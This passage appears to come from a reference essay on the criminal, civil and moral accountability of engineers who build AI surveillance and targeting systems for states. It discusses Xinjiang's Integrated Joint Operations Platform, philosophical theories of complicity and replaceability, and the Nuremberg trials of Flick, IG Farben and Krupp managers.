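# Legal and moral accountability of AI engineers who build systems for state coercion

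## AI systems for state coercion and the forms of accountability

A central question is when engineers who help build AI systems for watching, identifying, detaining or attacking people should answer for what a government does with those systems. Most of these engineers work for private firms or state-owned contractors and do not make arrests themselves. The question is both moral and legal, and the relevant areas of law are criminal law, civil claims by victims, export controls and professional discipline. Since the trials after the Second World War, courts have judged industrialists, chemists and arms dealers who supplied governments. They have judged far fewer software engineers, so much of the argument about AI developers relies on analogies with older trades.

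### Coercion and crime

State coercion is a state's use or threat of force, detention or surveillance, lawful or not, to make people comply. Arresting a burglar on a judge's warrant is coercion, and so is repelling an invasion. An engineer who supplies software for either purpose has not, on those facts alone, helped anyone do wrong.

Surveillance can violate human rights law without making anyone an international criminal. *China's Algorithms of Repression* (Human Rights Watch, 2019) sets out the usual test of whether surveillance complies with that law. A state may collect and use personal data only under a clear and public law and for a legitimate aim such as public safety. It must use the least intrusive measure available, keep the intrusion proportionate to the aim, and have an independent body authorise and oversee it.

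The gravest abuses fall under international criminal law. Persecution is the deliberate and severe denial of basic rights to a group because of who its members are, and it is a crime against humanity when it is part of a widespread or systematic attack on civilians. Torture is the deliberate infliction of severe pain by or for an official, for instance to extract a confession. War crimes are serious breaches of the laws of armed conflict, such as deliberate attacks on civilians.

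Nearly every legal rule about helpers depends on whether the state's coercion was lawful, because a helper's guilt derives from someone else's wrong. If the state acted lawfully, its suppliers have nothing to be complicit in. Coercion that domestic law permits can still be unlawful, since persecution is an international crime even when a statute authorizes it.

People also disagree, sometimes for years, about where legitimate state coercion ends, while engineers are already building the systems. In 2022 the UN Human Rights Office concluded that China's abuses in Xinjiang "may constitute" crimes against humanity. Human Rights Watch (2026) says that they do. Neither organization is a court. Beijing dismissed the UN report and describes its measures as safeguarding social stability.

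### From data to arrest: the Xinjiang platform

Xinjiang, in China's far west, is home to about 13 million Uyghurs and other Turkic Muslims. From late 2016 the authorities held as many as a million people in camps for "political education", according to estimates that Human Rights Watch considers credible. One of the main surveillance systems behind the campaign is the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, which gathers information about residents and sends officials the names of people it flags. Human Rights Watch obtained a copy of the mobile app officials use to access the platform and had Cure53, a Berlin security company, reverse-engineer it.

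The process starts with collecting data on everyone. Checkpoints scan identity cards and faces, and some have "data doors" that also collect the identifying numbers of people's phones without their knowledge. Petrol stations record who fills which car. The platform also uses data on electricity use and parcel deliveries, and officials enter further details, including blood type and height in centimetres, during home visits that families apparently cannot refuse. The national identity number links all these records to one individual.

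The platform then flags departures from what its designers treated as normal. Much of this seems to rely on simple rules, such as investigating anyone who drives a car registered to someone else. Other triggers include a phone that drops off the network, a stay abroad that lasts "too long", and a relative who has opened a new phone account. The app also lists 36 "person types" for special attention, including people who collected money for mosques "with enthusiasm" and people who seldom use their front door.

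When a household uses an unusual amount of electricity, for example, an officer receives an alert in the app with the dates and the meter reading. The officer goes to ask for the reason and picks the answer from a menu: new appliances, renovation, farming, tools with no reasonable domestic use, or no explanation. The officer then records whether the police should investigate in depth. The process is shorter at checkpoints, where the code contains three possible instructions for a person the system has matched: collect information, hold the person for interrogation, or arrest the person immediately.

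Officials make the final decision alone. Human Rights Watch (2020) analysed a leaked list of more than 2,000 detainees from Aksu prefecture and found no sign that prosecutors or courts took part, although China's constitution requires one or the other to approve an arrest. The platform had flagged one woman on the list for "links to sensitive countries". She had received four calls from a foreign number that turned out to be her sister's.

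According to a leaked Communist Party bulletin, published in English translation as Inkyfada's *"Integrated Joint Operation Platform" Daily Essentials Bulletin* (2019), the platform flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang in one week of June 2017. Officials sent 15,683 of them to "education and training", the official name for the camps, and placed 706 in criminal detention. They therefore sent about 22 people to the camps without criminal process for each person they placed in criminal detention. The Chinese government called the leaked papers "pure fabrication and fake news", according to Inkyfada's *China Cables* (2019). ICIJ, the journalists' consortium behind the publication, quotes a specialist in classified Chinese documents who judged them "very authentic".

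These figures do not prove that the software caused each detention. An official who had worked with the platform told Human Rights Watch that after local arrest quotas came in, officers picked up drunkards and people who quarrelled with neighbours. The official said that tired officers later coached residents through the questions and marked hardly anyone as suspicious. An engineer could fairly cite this human discretion between alert and detention, but the officers still spent their days working through lists that the platform had produced.

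Human Rights Watch examined one version of the app, from November 2017, and never saw the central system, which may be cruder than the authorities advertise. It is unclear how much that system uses machine learning beyond components such as face recognition.

The builders are easier to identify, at least as companies. China Electronics Technology Group Corporation (CETC), a state-owned military contractor, announced in March 2016 that it had won a contract for a program to collate data on citizens' everyday behaviour and predict terrorism. Hebei Far East Communication System Engineering Company, then a CETC subsidiary, wrote the app. The Chinese company Face++ provided its face-matching function, and Baidu provided its maps. Other firms supplied the wider campaign. An Associated Press investigation in Fortune (2025) found that administrators graded residents by risk, often on a 100-point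 scale with deductions for growing a beard or being Uyghur. Leaked emails indicated that software from Landasoft, a Chinese surveillance firm, was central to the detentions, according to the agency's account of its methods in The Independent. The emails often mentioned American companies. IBM and the others that replied said they had complied with all laws and export controls.

Kondi (2026), in *Monitoring the Frontier*, used Chinese procurement and corporate records to trace purchases in Xinjiang, Tibet, Inner Mongolia and Hong Kong. Police bureaus there are still buying AI-enabled biometric equipment, largely through domestic distributors. Manufacturers under US sanctions, such as Hikvision, remain major suppliers, so the sanctions have not driven them out of business in China.

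### Other kinds of system

Face recognition is part of the Xinjiang platform and also exists as a separate product that compares camera images with a watchlist. Deportation and case-ranking platforms combine government and commercial records so that officials can find people and decide whom to pursue first. The Intercept's *The AI Doomsday Future Is Not Inevitable* (2026) reports that the US immigration agency ICE uses Palantir software to track and round up immigrants. Military target-selection systems sift intelligence and propose what to strike. A June 2026 statement from the digital-rights network APC, *Joint statement; AI-accelerated warfare must stop*, cites reporting that the Maven Smart System and Anthropic's language model Claude supported attacks on Iran. Spyware such as Predator takes over a target's phone and copies what is on it.

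### Who does what inside a firm

In practice, "the engineer" is several people. A researcher develops a general method, such as a model that judges whether two photographs show the same face, and may never learn who uses it. Another engineer customises the product for a particular buyer. A field engineer installs the system on the customer's premises, trains the users and returns to repair it when it breaks. A product manager decides which of the customer's requests become features, and an executive decides whether to sign the contract and can later end it.

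The people who know how a system is used are often not the people who can stop its sale. A field engineer may have watched the police use the system but have no say over the sale, while the executive who could stop it has never seen the control room and may prefer not to see it. Philosophers call the resulting difficulty in assigning blame the problem of many hands.

The code of the Xinjiang app shows how much an engineer's role matters to accountability. Baidu's route planner is a tool that any delivery driver could use, but the app's data-entry page had officers select where they were collecting information, and one option was "in political education camps". The code also contained a sample record, evidently for testing, about an invented suspect who turns up in "inappropriate locations" and displays "strong religiousness". An engineer could hardly work on such a page without learning something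 about the customer's purpose. This is not proof against any individual, since the police may have supplied the wording. Human Rights Watch traced the app to a company but not to particular programmers, and neither CETC nor the subsidiary had answered its letters when it published.

### Complicity and the state of mind

Complicity is responsibility for helping with a wrong that someone else commits. Its usual legal form is aiding and abetting, which means giving someone practical help or encouragement in committing a crime.

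Suppose a locksmith copies a key and the customer uses it to burgle a neighbour's flat. Keys are dual-use, meaning they have both harmless and harmful uses. If the customer gave no hint of the plan, the locksmith helped with the burglary but is guilty of nothing, because the locksmith lacked the mental element, which is the knowledge or intention a person must have to be guilty of an offence.

If a customer tells a locksmith about a plan to burgle a neighbour, and the locksmith still cuts the key at the normal price, the locksmith is liable under a knowledge test, which requires only that a helper know the help would assist the crime. Under the stricter purpose test, the locksmith may well escape liability, having acted for the fee and not to make the burglary easier. A locksmith who starts to suspect a plan and asks to hear no more is wilfully blind, which some courts treat as knowledge.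 One who goes to the neighbour's door and files a key to fit the lock has customised the product and can hardly claim it was an ordinary sale.

General AI models are dual-use to an unusual degree. The US military, for example, has used Claude in a war as a customer. In September 2026 Anthropic disclosed that it had disrupted a suspected Chinese government-aligned intelligence operation that was misusing the same family of models, according to Human Rights in China's *HRIC Digital Rights Report* (2026). A developer may have worked on the model behind both uses but could have known very different things about each.

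### Five forms of accountability

An engineer can be held to account in five ways, and they differ in who acts and in what the engineer stands to lose.

| Form | Who imposes it | What it can cost the person |
|---|---|---|
| Moral blame | Victims, colleagues, the public, the person's own conscience | Reputation, friendships, sometimes a job |
| Criminal liability | A criminal court, usually after a public prosecutor brings charges | Prison, a fine, a criminal record |
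| Civil liability | A civil court, after an injured person sues | Damages and legal costs, which an employer or insurer may cover |
| Administrative penalty | A government agency, such as an export-control or sanctions office | A fine, a trade ban, frozen assets |
| Professional discipline | A licensing board or professional society | A reprimand, suspension, loss of licence or membership |

The same conduct can lead to one form of accountability or several. In English and American law, a prosecutor must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, but a person who sues usually has to show only that the claim is more likely true than not, so a case too weak for a conviction may still win damages. Victims generally sue companies, as they did over Golden Shield, China's national police network. Of these forms, professional discipline is the least likely to affect software engineers, because most of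 them don't need a licence to work.

A firm is a legal person, and its liability is separate from that of its staff. A sales manager may know that a police force wants to find members of a religious minority, while a programmer knows that the product can sort faces by ethnicity but thinks the buyer is a market-research company. Neither knows both facts, and perhaps neither is guilty. Some American courts have added together what different employees knew and attributed the total to the company, which can then be liable even though no single employee is.

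An individual can also be accountable when the company is not. The International Criminal Court can try only human beings, so it could try an executive but not the company. An engineer who secretly sells a police force access to a system, against the employer's orders, may be guilty when the employer is not.

Campaigners have so far addressed mainly companies. The APC statement makes demands of technology companies and states. Human Rights Watch addressed its 2019 recommendations to governments, the United Nations and companies operating in Xinjiang, and gave no separate advice to the people who write the code.

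## Moral arguments about blame when many people contribute

Campaigners who address only the company leave open what each employee is to blame for. The political theorist Dennis Thompson named the problem of many hands in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). He was writing about governments, but software firms have the same problem.

When many people contribute to a harm, the usual response is to blame whoever is at the top, or the organisation as a whole. Thompson (2014) criticises both approaches in *Responsibility for Failures of Government*. A leader who publicly "takes responsibility" typically suffers few consequences, and the search for other culprits often stops there. Blaming only the organisation means treating all its members as equally guilty or excusing them all, so the executive who signed the contract is treated the same as the person who designed the logo.

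Computing makes it even harder to assign blame. In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described four barriers to accountability in computerised societies, which Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, including Nissenbaum, revisited in 2022. The first is the problem of many hands. The other three are that developers dismiss errors as unavoidable bugs, people blame the computer as if it were a moral agent, and firms own software without being liable for it. When police detain the wrong person, for example, the officer can blame the face-matching software and the developer can call the mismatch a bug.

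Suppose 200 engineers work on a surveillance product for a city's police, who use it to find 1,000 members of a religious minority and detain them all without charge. It is hard to say which engineer caused the detentions. Thompson suggests describing the outcome more narrowly. After an oil spill, nobody may be able to say who caused the environmental damage, but investigators can often find out who skipped the usual precautions when drilling the well. Similarly, they might find out who at the surveillance firm added a search field for religion and who decided to keep location records for ten years.

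Braham and van Hees call this fragmented responsibility, meaning that different people are responsible for different features of an outcome. They distinguish it from a responsibility void, where several people's actions lead to an outcome for which none of them is responsible. Fragmented responsibility should be more common than voids in software firms, since they usually record who wrote and approved each change. But Thompson (2017) concedes in *Designing Responsibility* that the harm can exceed the total blame even after everyone has received a fair share.

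### Taking part and helping

Christopher Kutz, a philosopher at Berkeley, argues that people can be accountable for harm they caused together even if each made little difference to it. His example is the Allied bombing of Dresden in 1945. About 8,000 airmen took part, and the firestorm would have been much the same without any one of them. In *Complicitous Accountability* (2010), a chapter of a book first published in 2000, Kutz still holds each airman accountable in some form, because each intentionally took part in what they did together. *Christopher Kutz on Complicity*, a short account of the book, lists what such an airman might owe: regret, remembrance, self-scrutiny, and perhaps active support for peace with Germany, none of which requires a court.

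All 200 engineers intentionally take part in a project, but what they understand its purpose to be matters for blame. If managers explained at the first meeting that the police wanted to round up a minority, everyone who stayed took part in that project, including the person who only kept the database running. If the team believed it was building a system to find stolen cars, its members took part in a different project, which the police then abused. Most real cases fall between these two, with a vague brief about "public safety" and a few people who know more.

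Some philosophers object that an intention with no causal effect is too weak a basis for liability. An engineer whose code nobody ever ran may have had the same intention as a colleague whose code led officers to someone's home, and it seems odd to treat them as equally liable. Another difficulty is that many employees intend little beyond doing their jobs. *Complicity and Conditions of Agency* argues that such employees can still be complicit, because a professional role depends on the principles of the organisation that created it. On that view, the database engineer cannot separate the job from the firm's purpose.

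In *On Complicity and Compromise*, Lepora and Goodin (2013) argue that a person is complicit only if they voluntarily do something that contributes to another's wrong, knowing about both the wrong and their contribution. Culpable ignorance of the contribution can take the place of knowledge, and the helper need not share the wrongdoer's aim. This standard is close to the knowledge test in law. The degree of blame depends on how bad the wrong is, how responsible the helper is for helping, how large the contribution is and how far the helper shares the wrongdoer's purpose.

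A set of reading notes, *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity*, gives the formula:

blame = (responsibility × badness × contribution) + (responsibility × shared purpose)

Nobody can measure these quantities, but invented numbers between 0 and 1 show how the formula works. In each case below, the badness of the detentions is 1. The engineer who knowingly added the religion field, and did it for the salary, might score 0.9 for responsibility, 0.3 for contribution and 0 for shared purpose, for a total of 0.27. The database engineer, who has read one worrying newspaper article, might score 0.4 for responsibility, 0.05 for contribution and 0 for shared purpose, for a total of 0.02. A third engineer might also contribute only 0.05 but score 0.9 for responsibility and 0.8 for shared purpose, because of a strong wish to see the minority locked up. That engineer's total would be about 0.77.

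In this formula, malice can outweigh a much larger contribution, which may be right for judging character but is awkward for judging what engineers did to the detainees. As written, the second half of the formula also leaves out how bad the wrong was, so sharing the purpose of a petty wrong would add as much blame as sharing that of a massacre. The formula is more useful for indifference, because its first half does not require a shared purpose, so an engineer who worked only for the money is still to blame.

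### "Someone else would build it"

Any of the 200 could accept all this and still say that refusing would have been pointless, because the firm would have found a replacement within a month.

"Someone else would have done it" is a poor excuse. Thompson points out that if it clears one person because a second would have done the work, it also clears the second because a third would have, and so on until nobody is responsible. He therefore counts an act as a cause if it would have been necessary had no other sufficient act been present. But his point does not help an engineer who is deciding whether to take the job and also wants to know whether refusing would do any good.

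In *It makes no difference whether or not I do it* (1975), the British philosopher Jonathan Glover considers a scientist who takes a job developing chemical weapons. The scientist thinks the country should not do such research but says, correctly, that someone else would take the post. Glover finds this argument hard to answer for anyone who, like him, judges acts by their consequences.

Glover first rejects a weaker claim, that one's own part is too small to matter. In his example, a hundred armed bandits raid a village, and each eats one villager's lunch. A week later, the bandits have moral doubts, so each instead takes a single bean from each of a hundred plates. The villagers lose their lunch again, but each bandit believes he has harmed nobody because no villager could notice the loss of one bean. Glover concludes that when small contributions add up to a noticeable harm, each contribution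 counts as a fraction of that harm.

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) imagines a thousand torturers who used to have one victim each. Each turned a switch a thousand times, until the victim was in severe pain. Now each presses a button that turns the switch once for every one of the thousand victims. The victims suffer as much as before, though no torturer makes anyone's pain perceptibly worse. Parfit argues that each torturer acts just as wrongly as before, because they knowingly inflict the suffering together.

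Parfit also rejects dividing a harm into equal shares, which would assign each engineer at the surveillance firm five of the 1,000 detentions. If only one engineer could get the face matching to work, and the product was useless without it, all 1,000 detentions depended on that person. None depended on an engineer the team could easily have spared, though that engineer may still have acted wrongly. When two people shoot a third at the same moment and either shot would have killed, neither made a difference alone, but Parfit holds that both did wrong as members of a group that together killed someone.

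The torturers' case only partly resembles that of the engineer and the replacement, because all thousand torturers are pressing buttons and the replacement has done nothing yet. Parfit also thinks that replaceability can matter when someone is deciding what to do. In one of his cases, four people on a platform can save a hundred trapped miners. If a fifth person is ready to step in, one of the four should leave and save ten people elsewhere.

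In one of Parfit's examples, a victim has drunk poison and will die painfully within minutes. Someone else can save another person's life, but only in a way that kills the victim at once and painlessly. Parfit thinks the rescuer should go ahead, since the poisoner has already made the victim's death certain. An engineer can use this reasoning only if the harm would happen anyway and taking the job achieves some separate good, and a salary is unlikely to be enough.

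Glover answers the weapons scientist by pointing to side effects. A scientist who declines can do useful research instead, while the person who takes the post might never have done any. Refusing on principle may also influence colleagues, and acts of moral independence, in Glover's words, "help to create a climate where social pressures are less". A scientist who takes the job planning to work as slowly as possible may become deceptive outside work too. Some effects reinforce themselves, as when each refusal makes the next one easier, though nobody can say in advance how many refusals it takes to start this process. Glover admits that the overall balance can favor taking the job for an obscure scientist with a large family and no other prospects.

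Bernard Williams had already described a very similar person in *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (1973). George has just finished a doctorate in chemistry, is in poor health and cannot find work. His wife's job supports the family, and their small children are suffering from the strain. An older colleague can get George a job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons, which George opposes. If he declines, the job will go to a man who has no such objection and is likely to push the research faster.

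Under utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one with the best overall results, George should take the job. Williams does not think side effects will change this answer, because George is too obscure to set an example, but he thinks the answer is wrong. In his view, people are specially responsible for what they do themselves, and George's opposition to these weapons is one of the commitments that make up his life. Williams argues that it is absurd to expect George to drop it whenever other people's plans change which act would have the best results. He does not think this settles every case. In another of his examples, soldiers are about to shoot twenty captives but offer to release nineteen if a visitor, Jim, will shoot one. Williams supposes Jim should probably do it.

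Glover answers that other people may be worse off because George keeps his hands clean. He adds that one can admire a man who refuses and still think he decided wrongly. The argument from integrity is also limited as an account of blame. It explains why George may turn the job down, but it doesn't apply to the rival, who has no such commitment to betray and will do most to advance the weapons.

The argument that someone else would do the work anyway is often factually wrong for engineers, because a replacement takes time to hire and may be less able. Officials in Xinjiang sent 15,683 people to the camps in a single week. If even one in a hundred of those detentions resulted from the software, delivering it a week later would have kept about 157 people out of the camps for a time. Even a small chance of preventing harm matters when many people are at risk. Parfit remarks that a nuclear engineer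 should not ignore a one-in-a-million risk of killing a million people. Similarly, if one engineer's refusal had a one-in-a-thousand chance of ending a contract that led to 1,000 detentions, it would spare one person on average.

The argument is strongest for an engineer whom the firm can immediately replace with someone equally skilled, whose refusal nobody would notice, and who can do some definite good by staying. Such people exist, but they are probably rarer among face recognition specialists than among people who maintain office networks.

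### When the customer is an elected government

Refusal seems harder to justify when a democratic government commissions the system. Suppose voters have chosen a party that promised to deport people with no right to stay, parliament has passed the statute and paid for the software, and judges can review each removal. A few hundred well-paid engineers then decline to write the software. Nobody elected them or can vote them out, and they have seen only a small part of the evidence on which ministers acted.

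Dobel observes in *Personal Responsibility and Public Integrity* that liberal and democratic theories grant discretion very grudgingly, even to public officials. A contractor's staff would seem to have a weaker claim to it. People of every opinion could also use the power to refuse. If one engineer may block a deportation system, another who thinks income tax is theft may block software that catches tax evaders.

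Refusal may also leave the work to less careful people. The engineers most likely to refuse are often those who would have insisted on measuring the error rate or having a human check each match. Without them the government still gets its system, and they keep a clear conscience while it wrongly arrests people whom those checks might have protected.

These objections are serious, but they conflict, because an engineer's refusal can veto the voters' programme only if no replacement would do the work. The conflict is weaker when staff act together at one of the very few firms able to build a system. Their refusal can amount to a veto, and they owe the public a better explanation than one person who quietly changes jobs does.

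A government's right to decide on a programme also does not entitle it to any particular person's labour. Someone who votes against a deportation law must still obey it, but need not take a job enforcing it. If the state cannot do without a firm's engineers, it can ask parliament for a law compelling them to help, and defend that law in public.

A programme deserves more deference where courts are independent and the people affected can vote and challenge the decision. It deserves very little where it removes those protections, since a majority can vote for persecution. The builders of the Xinjiang platform, which contributed to detentions that apparently bypassed the courts, can hardly appeal to democratic authority.

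Democratic authority counts heavily against secret sabotage. An engineer who resigns leaves an elected government free to hire someone else, but one who stays and secretly spoils the face matching overrules the voters and may get the wrong people arrested. The same objection applies to the go-slow that Glover's scientist considers, when the research is lawful.

The claim that a careful insider does less harm than a likely replacement is sometimes true and needs checking in each case. A product manager who can insist on human review, and would leave if overruled, has a fair case for staying. A database engineer with no say over such safeguards has a weaker one, because "better me than someone worse" would then justify staying however badly the police behaved.

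### Ignorance, pressure and obedience

Thompson adopts the standard view that a person who contributes to an outcome is morally responsible for it unless excused by ignorance or compulsion. He reads both excuses narrowly. Ignorance does not excuse a person if it is deliberate or negligent. For example, an executive who tells the sales team to keep a customer's plans out of emails in order to deny knowing them is not excused by not having read them.

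True compulsion can remove all blame. *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity* assigns no blame to a bank teller who hands over money at gunpoint, because the teller contributes to the robbery but has no responsibility for it. Engineers are seldom compelled in this way. They are more often like the sea captain in Aristotle whom Thompson mentions. The captain did not choose the storm, but he can still choose whether to throw the cargo overboard or lose the ship.

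Under Thompson's test, blame depends on which alternatives were realistically available. An engineer with savings and two job offers could leave the surveillance firm. A colleague whose visa depends on the job may only be able to object in writing or ask for a transfer. That colleague deserves less blame for staying, but no less for volunteering to demonstrate the religion search to the police. Industrialists tried at Nuremberg raised a legal version of this excuse, the necessity defence.

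Obedience adds little to the excuses of ignorance and pressure, because a manager's instruction does not in itself hide facts or make refusal impossible. An engineer who would have lost everything by disobeying can plead pressure, and a junior engineer who reasonably believed the legal department's assurance that a court had approved each search can plead ignorance. The instruction alone does not excuse someone who knew the facts and could have borne the consequences of refusing.

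### When an engineer should find out

Engineers must sometimes ask questions, because negligent ignorance does not excuse them. Thompson holds that executives can be blamed for a subordinate's act they did not foresee if they should have known that mistakes of that kind were probable, and that this standard should be stricter when more is at stake. By the same standard, people at a surveillance firm can be blamed for abuse of their system even if they could not predict which officer would commit it, as long as anyone familiar with the customer would expect abuse of that sort.

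An engineer who maintains a general video-compression library cannot trace everyone who uses it and has no duty to try. But an engineer whom a police customer asks for a religion field has a duty to ask questions, because the possible harm is grave, the request is itself a warning, and asking the product manager takes five minutes. This duty arises well before anything is proven. It also grows with seniority, because a vice-president, unlike a new graduate, can demand to see the contract.

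The engineer should ask who will use the field, under what law, and what happens to the people identified with it. Police sometimes have good reasons for secrecy, so a refusal to answer does not prove wrongdoing. But an engineer who keeps building after a refusal can no longer claim to have had no reason for suspicion. If there are already many public reports about the customer, not having read them is a weak excuse for someone who works on that customer's account every day.

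It would be wasteful for 200 people each to run their own investigation. Thompson proposes making named people responsible for overseeing how an organisation works and for making or recommending changes, so that everyone knows whom to blame if they fail. These people need to be independent and well informed, but he admits that these requirements conflict, since the people who know most tend to depend on colleagues for their information. Other engineers at a surveillance firm could reasonably rely on such a reviewer until they see the reviewer approve something like the religion field without asking what it is for.

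### What somebody actually knew

All these judgments depend on assumptions about what people know. Parfit stipulates that his torturers know the others are pressing their buttons, and George knows exactly what the laboratory does. The engineer who wrote the religion field may say that the work order called it "category 7" and that nobody explained the codes. If that is true, the engineer may have done nothing worse than fail to ask, but an engineer who is lying about it knowingly helped to detain 1,000 people. Moral argument can establish how much blame attaches to each version, but finding out which one happened requires evidence, such as the work order, notes of the meetings with the police, or the account of a colleague who attended and is willing to talk.

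## The Nuremberg trials of Flick, IG Farben and Krupp

The Allied armies that occupied Germany after the Second World War captured evidence of this kind, including telegrams, letters to ministries and minutes of construction meetings. American prosecutors used it against the managers of Friedrich Flick's coal and steel group, the chemical company IG Farben, and the steel and arms maker Krupp. In the Farben trial alone, the two sides submitted 6,384 documents and called 189 witnesses.

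These trials followed the trial of Hermann Göring and other leading Nazis before the International Military Tribunal at Nuremberg. In December 1945 the four occupying powers passed Control Council Law No. 10, the legal basis for trying further suspects. The Americans held twelve such trials, of 185 people in all, including doctors, generals and SS officers. *The Nature of the Nazi State* (Lustig, 2011) describes how the prosecutors chose three industrial companies from a longer list. The judges were American state judges, law school deans and practising lawyers, few of them well known.

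### Why the defendants were managers

The United Nations War Crimes Commission's *Law Reports of Trials of War Criminals* (1949) set out the Flick judgment at length and covered Farben and Krupp in the next volume. The Farben judges quoted the International Military Tribunal's view that crimes against international law "are committed by men, not by abstract entities". They added that the company itself was not before them and that they could not punish it.

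The Allies had ways of dealing with companies besides trials. *Capitalism's Victor's Justice?* (Baars, 2013) recounts that the Potsdam Agreement of August 1945 provided for breaking up the main German cartels, expropriating their property and shares, and shipping heavy machinery to the Allies as reparations.

The prosecutors therefore argued that the managers had committed crimes through the company. They had to prove that each defendant took part in a crime, or that he knew of it and authorised or approved it. A seat on the managing board, the Vorstand, was not enough to convict a manager, but acting through the company did not excuse him. Law No. 10 helped the prosecution by covering anyone who "took a consenting part" in a crime or was connected with plans or enterprises involving it.

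Flick's lawyers argued that international law applied only to states and their officials. The judges replied that it also binds private citizens, and that a businessman's guilt differs from an official's only in degree.

| | Flick | IG Farben | Krupp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defendants tried | 6 | 23 (a 24th was too ill) | 12 |
| Charges | Forced labour; plunder; forced purchases of Jewish-owned firms; supporting the SS; SS membership | Aggressive war and conspiracy; plunder; forced labour, poison gas and drug experiments; SS membership | Aggressive war and conspiracy; plunder; forced labour |
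| Convicted | 3 | 13 (9 for plunder and 5 for forced labour, including one for both) | 11 |
| Acquitted | 3 | 10 | 1 |
| Longest sentences | Friedrich Flick, 7 years; Otto Steinbrinck, 5 | Otto Ambros and Walter Dürrfeld, 8 years each | Alfried Krupp and two other managers, 12 years each; Krupp also forfeited his property |
| Early release | Flick left prison in 1950 | The last prisoners left in 1951 | The last prisoners left in 1951, and Krupp recovered his property |

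The commission's opening summary of the Farben case gives seven years as the longest sentence, but its full list gives eight. Two convicted Farben managers went free at once because they had already been in custody for longer than their sentences. On 31 January 1951 John McCloy, the American High Commissioner for Germany, freed a third of the remaining Nuremberg prisoners. Lustig counts the industrialists among the main beneficiaries.

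### Armaments work and aggressive war

The prosecutors charged the Farben managers, but not Flick's group, with aggressive war. They treated Carl Krauch as the most important of the Farben managers. Krauch was a chemist on Farben's board who from 1938 also advised Göring's economic administration on expanding chemical production, which made him the person at Farben most likely to have helped prepare the war.

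The judges held that rearmament was not in itself a crime. A manager who took part in it was guilty only if he knew that it served a plan for aggressive war, and the judges found no proof that Krauch or the other defendants knew. Hitler had disclosed his plans at four secret meetings between November 1937 and November 1939, and no defendant attended any of them. In public he spoke of peace and signed non-aggression pacts. Secrecy rules kept people in the arms programme from learning what happened outside their own field. Wilhelm Keitel, the head of the armed forces high command, had opposed Krauch's appointment because he did not want a civilian to learn about armaments.

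The prosecution argued that the scale of production must have shown the defendants what it was for. The judges thought this might be true of military experts, who could compare Germany's strength with that of its neighbours, but the defendants were chemists, lawyers and salesmen. But according to Baars, an American wartime investigation quoted Farben witnesses who said they had known of Hitler's plans and fully agreed with them. One of them, the director Georg von Schnitzler, called Farben "completely responsible for Hitler's policy". The tribunal still found that the evidence against him fell far short of proof beyond reasonable doubt.

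The managers could not plead ignorance for what they did after September 1939, when everyone knew that Germany was at war. For the charge of waging aggressive war, the judges therefore distinguished leaders from followers. They reasoned that if supplying the war effort were enough to convict, the farmer who grew more food and the housewife who saved fat for munitions would be guilty too. They also thought it unfair to make a citizen decide in wartime whether his country was the aggressor, when a wrong answer could make him a criminal or a traitor.

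In 1946 the International Military Tribunal had set a strong precedent by acquitting Albert Speer, the armaments minister, on the aggressive-war counts, though it convicted him over slave labour. If Speer had not waged aggressive war by running arms production, a company supplying him could hardly have done so. The comparison with the housewife is less convincing, because a court could convict a man who advised the government on national chemical capacity without having to convict her.

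Judge Paul Hebert agreed with the acquittals but not with much of the reasoning. The Krupp judges dismissed the same charges before the defence had presented its case.

The Farben tribunal also borrowed a conspiracy rule from the United States Supreme Court. A seller does not join a conspiracy merely by supplying goods to the conspirators. The seller must know of the conspiracy, and proof that the seller knew the buyer would use the goods illegally is not enough to show this.

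### Necessity and the case of Bernhard Weiss

Both leaders and followers could be charged over forced labour. All three firms had used prisoners of war, concentration camp inmates and civilians deported from occupied countries. The managers pleaded necessity, claiming that they had acted under a threat that left them no real choice.

In Flick's case the government set production quotas, and its labour offices assigned workers to meet them. Anyone who obstructed the programme could be punished for sabotage, sometimes by death. Even the prosecution conceded that the defendants had reason to fear drastic action if they refused. The judges took their test for the defence of necessity from an American textbook, *Wharton's Criminal Law*. The act must avoid an evil that is "both serious and irreparable", there must be no other adequate escape, and the remedy must not be disproportionate to the evil.

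The prosecutors said the defence of necessity also required a clear and present danger. The judges found that this danger existed because police and officials were ready to punish any obstruction. Under Law No. 10, superior orders did not excuse a crime, but the judges did not read this as abolishing the necessity defence. They accepted it for four of the six defendants: Otto Steinbrinck, Odilo Burkart, Konrad Kaletsch and Hermann Terberger.

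The judges described the danger to the managers at length but did not weigh it against what the labourers suffered, even though proportion was part of the test they had quoted. Proportion may have seemed less pressing because they found that ill-treatment in Flick's plants was isolated and against company policy, and that some freed workers had publicly thanked the management.

Bernhard Weiss, Flick's nephew and assistant, lost the defence of necessity because of his role in expanding railway freight car production. With Flick's knowledge and approval, he sought a higher production quota for the group's Linke-Hofmann works and took a leading part in obtaining Russian prisoners of war to fill it. The plant's management, not the government, initiated the plan, and its admitted aim was to keep the works running near capacity. Suppose the government had ordered 100 cars and Weiss had asked to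 build 150. On the tribunal's reasoning, he could plead necessity for the workers who built the first 100, but hardly for those he requested to build the other 50.

The judges denied Flick and Weiss a complete defence. They took into account that the authorities expected every firm to use its full capacity, and sentenced Weiss to two and a half years in prison. Flick's seven-year sentence also covered other crimes.

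The Farben judges turned this into a general rule. Following the International Military Tribunal, they asked whether a defendant still had a "moral choice". They held that a person could not plead necessity if he was responsible for the order, went beyond what it required, or acted on his own initiative. They convicted five of the 23 defendants over forced labour.

Hebert dissented. He accepted that Germany had been under a reign of terror, but he did not think terror had caused the managers' decisions. They needed workers to maintain production and willingly took the forced labour the government offered. One of them had testified that Farben did not object because "we simply did not have enough workers any longer". Hebert would have convicted 20 defendants on this charge, while his colleagues convicted five.

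The tribunal that tried Krupp refused its defendants the defence of necessity. It described the convictions of Flick and Weiss as an exception to a ruling in the Flick case that had otherwise accepted that defence. The Krupp judges asked whether the threat had overcome each man's will, and found that Krupp's managers had wanted the labour. They also held that even if Krupp would have lost his plant and the managers their jobs by objecting, this could not justify a choice that harmed workers who had no choice. The defendants in both trials had lived under the same police state. Krupp's managers may have been more eager than Flick's to use forced labour, but the outcomes differed partly because the judges asked different questions.

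### What the board of Degesch knew

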